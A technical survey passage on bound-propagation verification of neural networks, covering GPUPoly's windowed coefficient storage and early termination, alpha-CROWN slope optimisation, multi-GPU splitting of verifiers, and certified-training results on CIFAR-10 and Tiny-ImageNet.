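
Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, turned loss fusion off for CIFAR-10 because the results were generally better without it. They ran 300 training trials per benchmark to tune each method, so the extra time and memory needed for ten classes were evidently tolerable. They don't report the same choice for Tiny-ImageNet.

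In their tuning on CIFAR-10, the best CROWN-IBP settings at ε = 2/255 kept a substantial weight on the backward bound to the end of training, while those at 8/255 needed a final weight near zero. Training at 2/255 therefore runs the backward pass in many more epochs, so the time and memory it takes per step matter more.

Many recent methods don't need loss fusion because they don't run a backward bound pass in training. Kaulen and colleagues describe the state of the art as based on interval bounds, usually combined with attacks. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on an attacked image, while SABR propagates intervals from a smaller box around an attacked image. IBP bounds all the margins in one interval pass, so its cost isn't proportional to the number of classes.

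### What loss fusion doesn't change

A fused bound usually can't certify a test image, because the bound on S must be below 2. Each wrong class's exponential is then below 1, so every margin is positive. With many classes, this test is far too strict. If 199 wrong classes all have a margin of 4, the network is robust on that image, but S is 4.6. The bound on S would drop below 2 only if all the margins exceeded 5.3.

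Certification therefore needs a separate bound on each margin. A backward pass for 1,000 classes again has 999 rows, though these rows need less memory than in training. Xu and colleagues avoided this pass by computing all their verified test errors with IBP, which was reasonable because their training had ended with many epochs of pure interval bounds.

Fusion also does not tighten the hidden-layer bounds, which still come from interval propagation. Tighter bounds require computing linear bounds on the hidden neurons, and the cost of computing them depends on the number of neurons, not the number of classes.

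## Exploiting convolutions and skipping stable neurons

Backward bound passes give tighter hidden-layer bounds than interval arithmetic, but full CROWN needs a row of the coefficient matrix A for every hidden neuron. In a convolutional network, a program can shorten most of these rows because many of their entries are zero. In any ReLU network, it can also skip the rows for neurons that a faster method has proved stable. Neither change loosens the bound on the output, whereas CROWN-IBP does.

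### Windows in a convolutional network

A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the previous layer. With 3 × 3 filters, the window covers 3 × 3 positions in every channel. Each neuron in that window has its own 3 × 3 window one layer further back, and together these cover 5 × 5 positions. In each earlier layer, neurons outside the area covered can't influence the original neuron, so their entries in its row of A are always zero.

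Müller and colleagues call the neurons of an earlier layer that can influence a given neuron its dependence set. In a convolutional network, this is a block of W × W positions with all the channels. W starts at 1, for the neuron itself. A step back through a layer with filter size f and stride s, the number of positions the filter moves between neighbouring outputs, changes W to

W_next = (W − 1)·s + f

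The activation step only rescales coefficients, so it leaves W as it is.

The table applies this formula to the earlier example, in which every layer has 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, or 65,536 neurons. All filters are 3 × 3 with stride 1. The last column gives the memory for the rows of a whole layer at four bytes per coefficient:

| Layers crossed | Window | Coefficients per row | Memory for 65,536 rows |
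|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 576 | 0.15 GB |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 1,600 | 0.42 GB |
| 3 | 7 × 7 | 3,136 | 0.82 GB |
| 5 | 11 × 11 | 7,744 | 2.0 GB |
| 10 | 21 × 21 | 28,224 | 7.4 GB |
| 16 | 33 × 33 | 69,696 | 18.3 GB |
| Full rows | 32 × 32 | 65,536 | 17.2 GB |

After three layers, a row has about 21 times fewer coefficients than a full one. After sixteen, the window is larger than the image, so a row no longer has fewer coefficients. If the network pads the edges of its grids, neurons near an edge still depend on only part of the image, and about 40% of the entries in A are zero even then. A format that gives every row a window of the same size can't take advantage of those zeros.

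Windows save time as well as memory. Computing each coefficient in a step through one of these convolutions takes 9 × 64 = 576 multiplications. A full row therefore takes 37.7 million, as many as the layer takes in an ordinary forward pass. A row with a 5 × 5 window takes only 0.9 million, so the earlier estimate of one forward pass per row is too high for neurons with small windows.

As long as the windows are smaller than the image, the work and memory for each row don't depend on the size of the grid. Doubling the image side multiplies the time and memory for these rows by 4 rather than 16, because there are 4 times as many neurons. The growth in time and memory from doubling the number of channels is no smaller than before.

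### How GPUPoly stores the windows

GPUPoly, the verifier by Müller and colleagues, uses these windows to run DeepPoly on a GPU. The older CPU version of DeepPoly also avoids storing zeros, by storing each coefficient with the index of its neuron. Looking up scattered indices is inefficient on a GPU, which works fastest when many threads do the same operation on neighbouring numbers.

GPUPoly instead stores each window as a dense block. All the neurons in a layer have windows of the same size, so the blocks form a matrix with one row per neuron and W × W × C columns, where C is the number of channels in the layer the pass has reached. GPUPoly can calculate the windows' positions, so it doesn't have to store them. Without padding, the window of the neuron at position (w, h) starts at (Sw, Sh), where S is the product of the strides of the layers crossed. After two layers with stride 2, for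 example, the windows of neighbouring neurons start four positions apart.

The linear step applies a separate small transposed convolution to each row, mapping the coefficients in one window to the next, larger window. GPUPoly processes the rows and the earlier layer's channels in parallel. Within each row, it processes the window's positions one at a time.

As in any backward pass, GPUPoly adds the coefficients from the two branches of a residual block where they meet, but the two windows can differ in size. If one branch has two 3 × 3 convolutions and the other passes its values through unchanged, the windows are 5 × 5 and 1 × 1, and GPUPoly adds the single position to the middle of the larger window. The longer branch therefore determines how fast the windows grow.

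### Skipping stable neurons

A verifier needs bounds on a hidden neuron only to relax its ReLU. If interval bounds already show that the neuron is stable, the ReLU is exactly linear on its range, and tighter bounds would not change the relaxation. Müller and colleagues call the rule based on this fact early termination, and GPUPoly applies it.

1. **First limits.** An interval pass gives every hidden neuron a lower and an upper limit.
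2. **Selection.** At each ReLU layer, the program selects the neurons whose limits lie on both sides of zero. It copies their rows into a smaller matrix and keeps a list of the neurons they belong to.
3. **Backward pass.** The program takes the smaller matrix back towards the input. It recomputes the limits regularly on the way and removes the rows of neurons that have become stable.
4. **Update.** It assigns the new limits to the neurons on the list, then runs interval propagation forward again from this layer. The later layers now start from tighter limits, so more of their neurons may turn out to be stable without a backward pass.

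The saving grows with the share of stable neurons. If intervals prove 90% of a layer's neurons stable, the backward pass starts with a tenth of the rows. In the example with 65,536 neurons and 7 × 7 windows, this reduces the matrix from 0.82 GB to 82 MB. If intervals prove no neurons stable, GPUPoly takes about as long as it would without the rule, because the interval passes and the selection take little time compared with the backward passes.

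*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a newer verifier that works in the same order. It starts with intervals, runs backward passes only for unstable neurons, and skips the pass for any layer that has none. The paper justifies keeping stable neurons' interval limits by saying they are already as tight as CROWN's, which isn't generally true. In the two-input example, intervals put z + 1 in [1, 5], while a backward pass gives [1, 4]. The looser limit does no harm because the ReLU equals y = x on both ranges.

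Skipping stable neurons therefore leaves CROWN's output bound unchanged. DeepPoly, unlike CROWN, also inserts hidden-layer limits into its candidate bounds, so a looser limit on a stable neuron could in principle loosen a candidate bound. Müller and colleagues nevertheless state that GPUPoly gives the same result as the original algorithm.

### Removing rows during a backward pass

A neuron that is unstable under interval bounds may prove stable partway through its own backward pass. GPUPoly checks for this by inserting the limits of the layer the pass has reached. Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, use a stronger check. Their method runs forward mode first, so that during a backward pass it can insert the resulting linear bounds at the layer reached and immediately compute the limits they imply.

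This helps in the earlier example, where forward mode gives a lower bound of −56 and a backward pass gives −42. Suppose the network adds 50 to that output and passes it to another ReLU. Forward mode gives the ReLU's input a lower bound of −6, so the neuron looks unstable. After the backward pass goes through one hidden layer, the row is −1.5h₁ + 2.75h₂ + 18.5. The forward bounds give h₁ ≤ 7 and h₂ ≥ 0, so the input is at least 8 and the neuron is stable. In a deeper network, the program could drop this row and skip its remaining steps.

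The check multiplies A by a matrix with one column per perturbed input. For a CIFAR-10 image, this can mean 3,072 multiplications per coefficient, compared with 576 for the step through a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 channels. Kouvaros and colleagues therefore add a heuristic to decide when to run the check. The method must also keep the forward bounds in memory, which take up 0.8 GB per layer in the CIFAR-10 example when stored in full.

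They tested networks with between 92,000 and 21.8 million parameters. The method made bound propagation up to 40% faster on the residual networks ResNet18 and ResNet34, and had little or no effect on small networks. They report no loss of precision. To their knowledge, no earlier work had used the stability of ReLUs to speed up this kind of bound propagation, but in 2021 GPUPoly already removed rows during the pass. Their method adds the use of linear bounds in the check.

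### Groups of rows and rounding errors

Even with these savings, a matrix may not fit on the GPU. GPUPoly then propagates the rows backward in groups small enough to fit, one at a time. The same copying step that selects unstable neurons also creates these groups. Grouping reduces memory use but not the number of multiplications, and the pass may take longer if the groups are too small to use the GPU fully.

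GPUPoly also uses memory to protect against rounding errors, which most GPU implementations don't do. Computer arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A bound that is valid in exact arithmetic can therefore be slightly wrong as computed.

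To prevent this, GPUPoly stores every coefficient as an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. It also widens the terms of each sum to allow for rounding errors when the network itself runs. According to Müller and colleagues, this doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of arithmetic operations. It also rules out the standard matrix libraries, so they wrote their own multiplication routine. The 0.82 GB matrix in the example would take 1.64 GB in this form.

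### GPUPoly's running times

Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly on an Nvidia V100 GPU with 16 GB of memory against the CPU version of DeepPoly on a 14-core processor. The table gives the median time per image. DiffAI is a certified training method, and the last column follows from the two times:

| Network | Neurons | Training | CPU version | GPUPoly | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×500 | 3,010 | Ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
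| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,000 | Ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,020 |
| CIFAR-10, 6×500 | 3,010 | Ordinary | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,870 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 48,000 | DiffAI | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,300 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,000 | DiffAI | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,100 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,100 |

The paper's text reports speed-ups of 190 to 68,000 times, with a maximum of 250 times on ordinary networks. The upper end of the range matches the table, but the table's medians for ordinary networks imply speed-ups of 920 to 1,870 times. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

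Early termination accounts for much of the gap between the two groups of networks. The original DeepPoly runs a complete backward pass for every neuron that enters a ReLU, regardless of how the network was trained. DiffAI training leaves relatively few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly can skip most of this work. The figure of 68,000 therefore reflects a faster processor, a better storage format and far fewer rows.

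GPUPoly's best-known result is a median of 34.5 milliseconds per image on a 34-layer residual network with 967,000 neurons. This network was also trained with DiffAI. Two of the smaller residual networks came in a second version, trained on attacked images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which doesn't encourage tight bounds:

| CIFAR-10 network | Neurons | Training | ε | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
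| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 11.7 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 4.03 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 34.5 ms |

For ResNet18, the PGD version took about 23,000 times as long, although its perturbation set was much smaller. At 397 seconds per image, the 823 images in that test would take nearly four days. Training thus affected the running time far more than the number of neurons did.

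On networks with certified training, early termination works for most images, but when it fails, an image can take orders of magnitude longer. The average time per image may therefore be well above the median of 34.5 milliseconds. Times for the ordinary and PGD networks were roughly normally distributed, so the median is a better guide there.

GPUPoly's tighter hidden-layer bounds take longer to compute than CROWN-IBP's on the same GPU. On the DiffAI-trained MNIST network ConvBig, GPUPoly took 0.54 milliseconds, 2.4 times as long as CROWN-IBP's 0.22. On the ordinary network ConvSuper, GPUPoly took 266 milliseconds, almost 900 times as long as CROWN-IBP's 0.3, but CROWN-IBP verified no images on that network.

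### The same techniques in auto_LiRPA

GPUPoly is a separate C++ program, while auto_LiRPA works on networks defined in PyTorch. The library's project page, Verified-Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA* (2020), dates its memory-efficient GPU implementation of backward bounds for convolutional layers to October 2020. This implementation, called patches mode, stores a small block of coefficients for each neuron instead of a full row, much as GPUPoly does.

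The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN uses auto_LiRPA for its bound computations. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents the verifier's settings for users of MATLAB, covers three that correspond to GPUPoly's techniques:

- **Convolution mode.** The default is "patches", which is efficient but may not work with every architecture. The alternative, "matrix", is slower but supports more architectures.
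- **Sparse intermediate bounds.** This restricts the backward passes for hidden layers to unstable neurons, and it is on by default.
- **CROWN batch size.** This limits how many rows a backward pass handles together. The page prints the default as 109, which is probably 10⁹ with a lost superscript. If so, the verifier doesn't split the rows of ordinary networks unless the user lowers the number.

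The techniques have these effects on a backward bound pass:

| Technique | Time | Memory | Output bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, or patches mode | Lower | Lower | Unchanged |
| Passes only for unstable neurons | Lower | Lower | Unchanged for CROWN |
| Removing rows during the pass | Lower if the checks are quick | Lower | Unchanged for CROWN |
| Groups of rows | Same or higher | Lower | Unchanged |
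| Interval coefficients against rounding errors | More than twice the operations | Doubled | Slightly looser, but valid despite rounding |

"Unchanged" refers to exact arithmetic. Programs that add numbers in a different order can still differ in the last digits.

The savings from windows and from skipping neurons multiply. Each row also takes less memory, so the groups of rows can be larger. By September 2022, auto_LiRPA supported the large CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet models from that year's verification competition, according to Verified-Intelligence.

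### Where the savings end

Each neuron in a fully connected layer depends on the whole previous layer, so its row in the coefficient matrix has no zeros to leave out. If the layer comes after convolutions, these rows stay full all the way back to the input. This is often tolerable because fully connected layers tend to be small. For a layer of 512 neurons, the matrix relating it to a convolutional layer of 65,536 neurons takes 134 MB per image.

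Attention, which Transformers use to combine information from different positions, is harder to handle. Each position can depend on every other one, so a single attention layer extends the dependence set to the whole input while the number of neurons stays large. A common image Transformer has 197 positions with 768 values each, or 151,296 values per layer, so a full matrix between two such layers takes 92 GB of memory for one image. GPUPoly supports only fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

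Strides make windows grow faster. With each step back through 3 × 3 layers with stride 2, W roughly doubles, from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and 31. The standard 18-layer residual network for 224 × 224 images has four groups of convolutions. A neuron's window in the image is 43 pixels wide at the end of the first group, then 99, 211 and 435 at the ends of the next three. Rows for the early layers are therefore short, but most rows for the last group cover the entire image. The last group has fewer neurons per layer (25,088), so there are fewer of these long rows.

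Skipping stable neurons works on any architecture, but it helps only if bounds that are quick to compute prove many neurons stable. In the later layers of deep networks with ordinary training, intervals prove almost no neurons stable, so the program has to start a backward pass for nearly every neuron, even if the pass then shows that many are stable.

Processing several images together can weaken this saving further. A program that uses one list of rows for the whole batch has to keep the row for every neuron that is unstable for at least one image. If each neuron were unstable for 5% of images, independently across images, a batch of 128 would need 99.9% of the rows. Separate lists avoid this, but they give each image a matrix of a different size, which makes the batch harder to process efficiently on a GPU.

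## Optimised slopes and splitting the work across GPUs

Using windows and skipping stable neurons make a backward bound pass faster without changing its result, but a verifier can also spend extra time and memory to get tighter bounds. CROWN and DeepPoly set the slope α of each relaxed ReLU's lower line to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use gradient steps to search for better slopes, a method now known as alpha-CROWN. It is still part of the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier, described in Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition.

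### Choosing slopes by gradient steps

The best slope for a neuron depends on which output the program is bounding. Suppose that x ranges over [−1, 1], a hidden neuron computes h = ReLU(x), and a shortcut also passes x on unchanged. The outputs h, h − x/2 and h − x all have a true minimum of 0. Replacing h with αx gives these lower bounds:

| Slope α | Bound on h | Bound on h − x/2 | Bound on h − x |
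|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

All three bounds are exact when each output has its own slope, but at least two are loose when the outputs share one.

Alpha-CROWN finds the slopes as follows.

1. **Start.** The program runs CROWN once and uses its slopes as starting values.
2. **Bound.** It runs the backward bound pass with the current slopes.
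3. **Gradient.** It differentiates the resulting bound with respect to every slope.
4. **Update.** It moves each slope in the direction that tightens the bound, then resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearer end.
5. **Repeat.** Steps 2 to 4 continue for a set number of rounds, and the program keeps the best bound.

For h − x/2, the bound is α − 0.5 when α is below 0.5, so its gradient is 1. One step of size 0.5 from α = 0 reaches the best slope. Every set of slopes along the way gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time.

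Upper bounds also depend on the slopes wherever a coefficient is negative, but the best slopes for upper bounds usually differ from the best slopes for lower bounds. Luna, the verifier described earlier, therefore optimises lower and upper bounds separately.

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the time for T optimisation steps as T full backward bound passes. Computing the gradients takes about as long again, because each matrix product requires only one more, GWᵀ. Training would require two, but here the weights are fixed. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, Luna and auto_LiRPA each ran 20 steps, which would take about as long as 40 bound passes.

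The total time depends on whether the program also optimises the hidden-layer bounds. If it computes them once and keeps them fixed, each step carries back only the output rows, and 20 steps for nine margins take as long as about 360 forward passes. If it also tunes the slopes in the hidden-layer passes, it must repeat full CROWN at every step. For the network with six layers of 500 neurons, 20 steps then take as long as about 40 × 1,700 = 68,000 forward passes.

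By default, auto_LiRPA keeps the hidden-layer bounds fixed, according to *Bound Options*. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes alpha-beta-CROWN as optimising these bounds jointly with the output bounds.

### What better slopes can and can't tighten

With fixed hidden-layer bounds, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that includes the upper line and both extreme lower lines of each unstable ReLU. According to *Fast and Complete*, gradient steps on a GPU can find such a bound 10 to 100 times as fast as a linear programming solver. Optimising the hidden-layer bounds too can give a tighter result than the linear program, which has to treat those bounds as constants.

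Joint optimisation can also make some hidden-layer bounds looser, because the gradient steps optimise only the output bound. Luna therefore uses the tighter of each new hidden-layer bound and the best earlier one.

Optimising the slopes can't remove all the looseness. In the two-input example, the upper bound of 3 on z uses only upper lines, so no choice of α brings it closer to the true maximum of 2. Chiu and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in a ReLU layer. One is the choice of lines, and the best slopes eliminate this error if the inputs to the ReLUs can take any values in a box. The other is that the box contains combinations of values that the network can't reach, and the slopes in that layer have no effect on this error.

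### How much memory the slopes need

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the slopes as a tensor, or multi-dimensional array, of size

layers × outputs × batch × neurons

where "neurons" means the neurons in one layer. The batch can be large because verifiers often use branch and bound, which splits a problem into many subproblems by fixing the signs of unstable neurons. A GPU bounds many subproblems together, and each has its own slopes. *Fast and Complete* recommends a batch that fills the GPU's memory, and its experiments used batches of 200 to 400.

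For a network with four hidden layers of 65,536 neurons each and nine margins to bound, one subproblem has 2.4 million slopes if every neuron is unstable. These slopes take 9.4 MB, so a batch of 200 subproblems takes 1.9 GB. Adam, auto_LiRPA's default optimiser, also stores a gradient and two running averages for every slope, which brings the batch's total to 7.5 GB.

As in training, the program also has to keep the coefficient matrices from the pass. They have one entry for each output-neuron pair, so they take up about as much memory as the slopes.

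The hidden-layer bounds can need far more slopes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, count them for a network with L layers of d neurons. Each hidden neuron needs its own bounds, and its backward pass has a slope for every unstable neuron in every earlier layer, with separate sets for the lower and upper bound. The total grows as O(L²d²), as does the size of the coefficient matrices that training has to store.

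To reduce this number, Wang and colleagues let all the neurons of a layer share one set of slopes, which leaves O(L²d). The table gives the memory for one problem if every hidden neuron is unstable, without the optimiser's extra values:

| Slopes | Six layers of 500 neurons | Four hidden layers of 65,536 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| For the lower bound on one output | 10 KB | 1 MB |
| For hidden-layer bounds, separate for each neuron | 20 MB | 206 GB |
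| For hidden-layer bounds, shared within each layer | 40 KB | 3.1 MB |

Sharing keeps the bounds valid but can loosen them, as the example with three outputs shows. In auto_LiRPA, sharing is an option that is off by default and recommended for very large models, where it saves memory but loosens the bound slightly. Sharing reduces only the number of slopes. The backward passes still have one row per hidden neuron, so their coefficient matrices stay the same size and the passes take as long as before.

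A verifier can also omit slopes for stable neurons, since their relaxation has no slope to choose. Luna creates slopes when a backward pass first reaches a layer, and only for neurons that are unstable under interval bounds. If a tenth of the neurons are unstable, this reduces slope memory by a factor of ten without loosening the bounds. Like skipping rows, it saves much less memory in deep networks with ordinary training.

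### Two ways to split a verifier between GPUs

When a computation doesn't fit on one GPU, the program can divide it among several. In a June 2026 preprint, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods from large-model training to auto_LiRPA and alpha-beta-CROWN. They ran all the experiments on two Nvidia A40 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each.

**Tensor parallelism** divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices. A linear step of the backward pass computes A′ = AW. Suppose that one GPU holds the left half of A's columns, A₁, and the matching top half of W's rows, W₁, while the other GPU holds A₂ and W₂. Then

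A′ = A₁W₁ + A₂W₂

Each GPU computes one of the products, and the GPUs then add their results. In the neighbouring layer, the program splits W by columns instead, so each GPU produces its own half of A′ and no addition is needed. A pair of layers split this way, which the preprint calls a sharded zone, therefore needs only one exchange per pass.

**Weight sharding**, or fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage of the weights. With two GPUs, each permanently stores half of every weight matrix. Just before a linear step, the GPUs exchange halves so that each has the full matrix, and right after the step each deletes the half it received. Each GPU still holds complete coefficient matrices and does the whole bound computation, so the second GPU saves memory but no time.

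Vorobyov and Ilyushin rejected a third method, which places different layers on different GPUs. They argue that a backward bound pass goes through all the layers, so the GPUs would have to send each other full weight matrices at every step.

### The memory model

To compare the two methods, Vorobyov and Ilyushin use a simple model of a network with d linear layers of width h. Each weight matrix has h² entries, and so does each coefficient matrix for a hidden layer. If C coefficient matrices are in memory at the same time, the peak number of entries is

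- on one GPU: (d + C)h²
- with tensor parallelism on P GPUs: (d + C)h²/P on each
- with weight sharding on P GPUs: (d/P + 1 + C)h² on each

The 1 in the last formula is the full weight matrix that a GPU assembles for the current step. With four layers and four live coefficient matrices, a single GPU holds 8 matrices. Weight sharding reduces this to 7 with two GPUs and 6 with four, but never to 5 or fewer, because every GPU keeps all four coefficient matrices as well as the assembled weight matrix. Tensor parallelism has no such lower limit in the model.

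### Tensor parallelism halves the memory but loosens the bounds

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested tensor parallelism on a network with 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and one output. The first weight matrix takes about 4 GB. With a batch of 2,048, CROWN needed 26.8 GB on one GPU and 13.5 GB on each of two, a reduction by a factor of 1.985, close to the ideal 2.

In deeper networks, the method loses precision. Full CROWN's backward passes for the hidden neurons inside a sharded zone would need further exchanges between the GPUs. The implementation avoids this by using interval bounds for those neurons. The table gives the largest difference from single-GPU CROWN on networks with 256 neurons per layer, at ε = 0.02. ONNX is a standard file format, and the networks in that format come from the 2022 verification competition:

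| Network | Sharded zones | Difference in lower bound | Difference in upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 256×2 | 1 | 0.00000003 | 0.00000003 |
| ONNX, 256×2 | 1 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| PyTorch, 256×4 | 2 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| ONNX, 256×4 | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| ONNX, 256×6 | 3 | 792 | 750 |

The bounds remained valid in every case, but a lower bound on a margin is very unlikely to prove anything if it is several hundred too low.

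Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the agreement with one zone to the absence of a ReLU between the split layers, but the network in their memory test has a ReLU there. A more general explanation is that the first zone contains the first hidden layer, where intervals are exact for a box-shaped input region.

The difference grows by a factor of 140 to 190 between the ONNX networks with two and three zones, or about 12 to 14 per additional layer. This is close to the growth in interval width estimated earlier for random weights. A network trained to have tight interval bounds should lose much less.

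Splitting the coefficient matrix by rows instead of columns would avoid the problem. The rows are independent, so each GPU could propagate its share back to the input and then send the other GPUs each neuron's final lower and upper bounds. These bounds would be as tight as on one GPU. Each GPU would need access to all the weights, which weight sharding could provide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not test this. They suggested instead running CROWN across the zones with carefully scheduled exchanges, but judged that it wasn't worth the engineering effort because weight sharding already gives exact bounds.

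### Weight sharding keeps the bounds exact

Weight sharding performs the same arithmetic in the same order as a single GPU. In all eight tests, which covered interval bounds and CROWN on networks of up to six layers, its bounds matched those from a single GPU to the last bit. Weight sharding is also simpler to program, taking about 100 lines of Python compared with 500 for tensor parallelism.

The table gives the memory for running CROWN on fully connected networks with 784 inputs. The baseline is the memory in use before the bound computation starts:

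| Width and layers | Baseline, one GPU | Baseline, sharded | Peak, one GPU | Peak, sharded | Peak saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096, 4 layers | 2,272 MB | 417 MB | 3,800 MB | 2,527 MB | 34% |
| 8,192, 4 layers | 8,760 MB | 1,594 MB | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB | 34% |
| 4,096, 8 layers | 9,721 MB | 930 MB | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB | 39% |

For widths of 1,024 or less, the peak saving was negligible, since the exchange between the GPUs needs memory of its own.

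Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 raised the single-GPU peak by a factor of 3.9, close to the factor of 4 expected from the h² term. The model's other predictions were too low. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes 67 MB, so four layers and four live coefficient matrices should need 0.54 GB, but the measured peak was seven times as high. Doubling the depth raised the peak by a factor of 4.4, but the model predicts at most a factor of 2 if C stays the same.

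If a program kept the coefficient matrices from every hidden-layer pass, as training does, its memory use would grow with the square of the depth, which here means a factor of about 4. That can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline, which the program records before computing any bounds, also grew by a factor of 4.3.

The model also underpredicts the savings. For four layers and two GPUs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate a peak saving of 12% to 21% but measured 34%. The weights can't account for this difference. In the four-layer network of width 4,096, they take up at most 0.27 GB, so moving half of them to another GPU frees no more than 0.13 GB, while the measured peak fell by 1.27 GB.

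Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the extra savings to memory that their model leaves out. This includes buffers that auto_LiRPA allocates while it prepares the network and that the sharded version avoids. If so, most of the saving comes from a difference in how the two versions manage memory, and a single-GPU program that avoided the same buffers might achieve much of it.

### Slopes take up more memory than weights

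Weight sharding saved almost nothing once the verifier optimised slopes and used branch and bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran ten rounds of branch and bound on the 256×6 MNIST network, whose weights take only about 1.5 MB:

| Subproblems per batch | Peak, one GPU | Peak on each GPU, sharded |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 211.7 MB | 215.7 MB |
| 4,096 | 1,537.3 MB | 1,541.4 MB |

The weights make up about 0.1% of the larger memory peak, and sharding them raised that peak by 4 MB. The sharded version's apparent 27-fold advantage in early runs arose because the single-GPU program automatically enlarged its batches, so the two versions were doing different work. The advantage disappeared when Vorobyov and Ilyushin added a setting that makes both versions process the same number of subproblems.

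They found the same pattern in larger networks and other architectures. An image Transformer with 0.3 MB of weights needed 1,020 MB on each GPU. In a large CIFAR-100 residual network, the weights take about 95 MB and the slopes more than 4 GB. Sharding raised that network's peak from 4,611 to 4,642 MB. Alpha-CROWN proved the property there without branching, so the number of subproblems can't explain the high peak. The 100 classes probably contribute, because each output has its own slopes. On the medium-sized version of the network, sharding lowered the peak by 3%, from 960 to 930 MB.

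These measurements rule out the weights as the main use of memory, but they are weaker evidence that the slopes are responsible. Vorobyov and Ilyushin put the slope tensors of the 256×6 network at about 1.5 GB for a batch of 4,096, which is nearly all of the peak memory use. By their formula, six layers of 256 neurons need only 25 MB for each output, and they give no breakdown that would explain the difference.

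The two peaks in the table imply that each subproblem adds about 0.37 MB, roughly 60 times the size of one set of slopes. The optimiser's values and the stored coefficient matrices also grow with the batch and probably account for part of this increase. A program that splits only the slopes between GPUs might therefore save less memory than the preprint suggests.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin list sharding the slopes and testing on four and eight GPUs as next steps. For branch and bound, the simplest way to shard the slopes would be to give each GPU a share of the subproblems. Each subproblem has its own slopes, optimiser values and coefficient matrices, so these would be divided too. Each GPU would still need a full copy of the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out this drawback in earlier work of this kind, but the copy takes only 1.5 MB for the 256×6 network. A single problem with many outputs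 could be divided by output in the same way, as long as the hidden-layer bounds stay fixed.

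## What still prevents training with linear bounds on large images

Loss fusion let Xu and colleagues train with linear bounds on Tiny-ImageNet and on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Each colour value could change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. The table gives the error rates on test images:

| Dataset | Network | Standard error, fused | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, fused |
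|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | CNN-7 | 78.42% | 87.96% | 87.31% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | DenseNet | 77.96% | 86.87% | 85.44% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet | 72.18% | 85.15% | 84.14% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNeXt | 78.58% | 87.70% | 86.95% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | WideResNet | 83.77% | 93.87% | 91.27% |

The fused method had the lower verified error in every row, by 0.65 to 1.43 percentage points on Tiny-ImageNet. The IBP figure for ImageNet comes from earlier work by Gowal and colleagues, so that gap may not be due only to the choice of bounds. Even with fusion, the network classified 16.2% of the 64 × 64 ImageNet test images correctly, and only 8.7% were both correct and certified.

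### Current results use interval bounds

The best results since then come from training on interval bounds and attacks together. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which starts with a teacher network trained on attacked images. The teacher is fairly accurate but hard to certify. A second network learns to reproduce the values that enter the teacher's last layer. Its loss also mixes the margins on an attacked image with interval lower bounds on the margins.

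*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) also uses a teacher. In its method, AD-CERT, the second network learns the teacher's class probabilities, and an ordinary IBP loss makes it certifiable.

The table gives certified accuracy, which is 100% minus the verified error:

| Dataset and image size | ε | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
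|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
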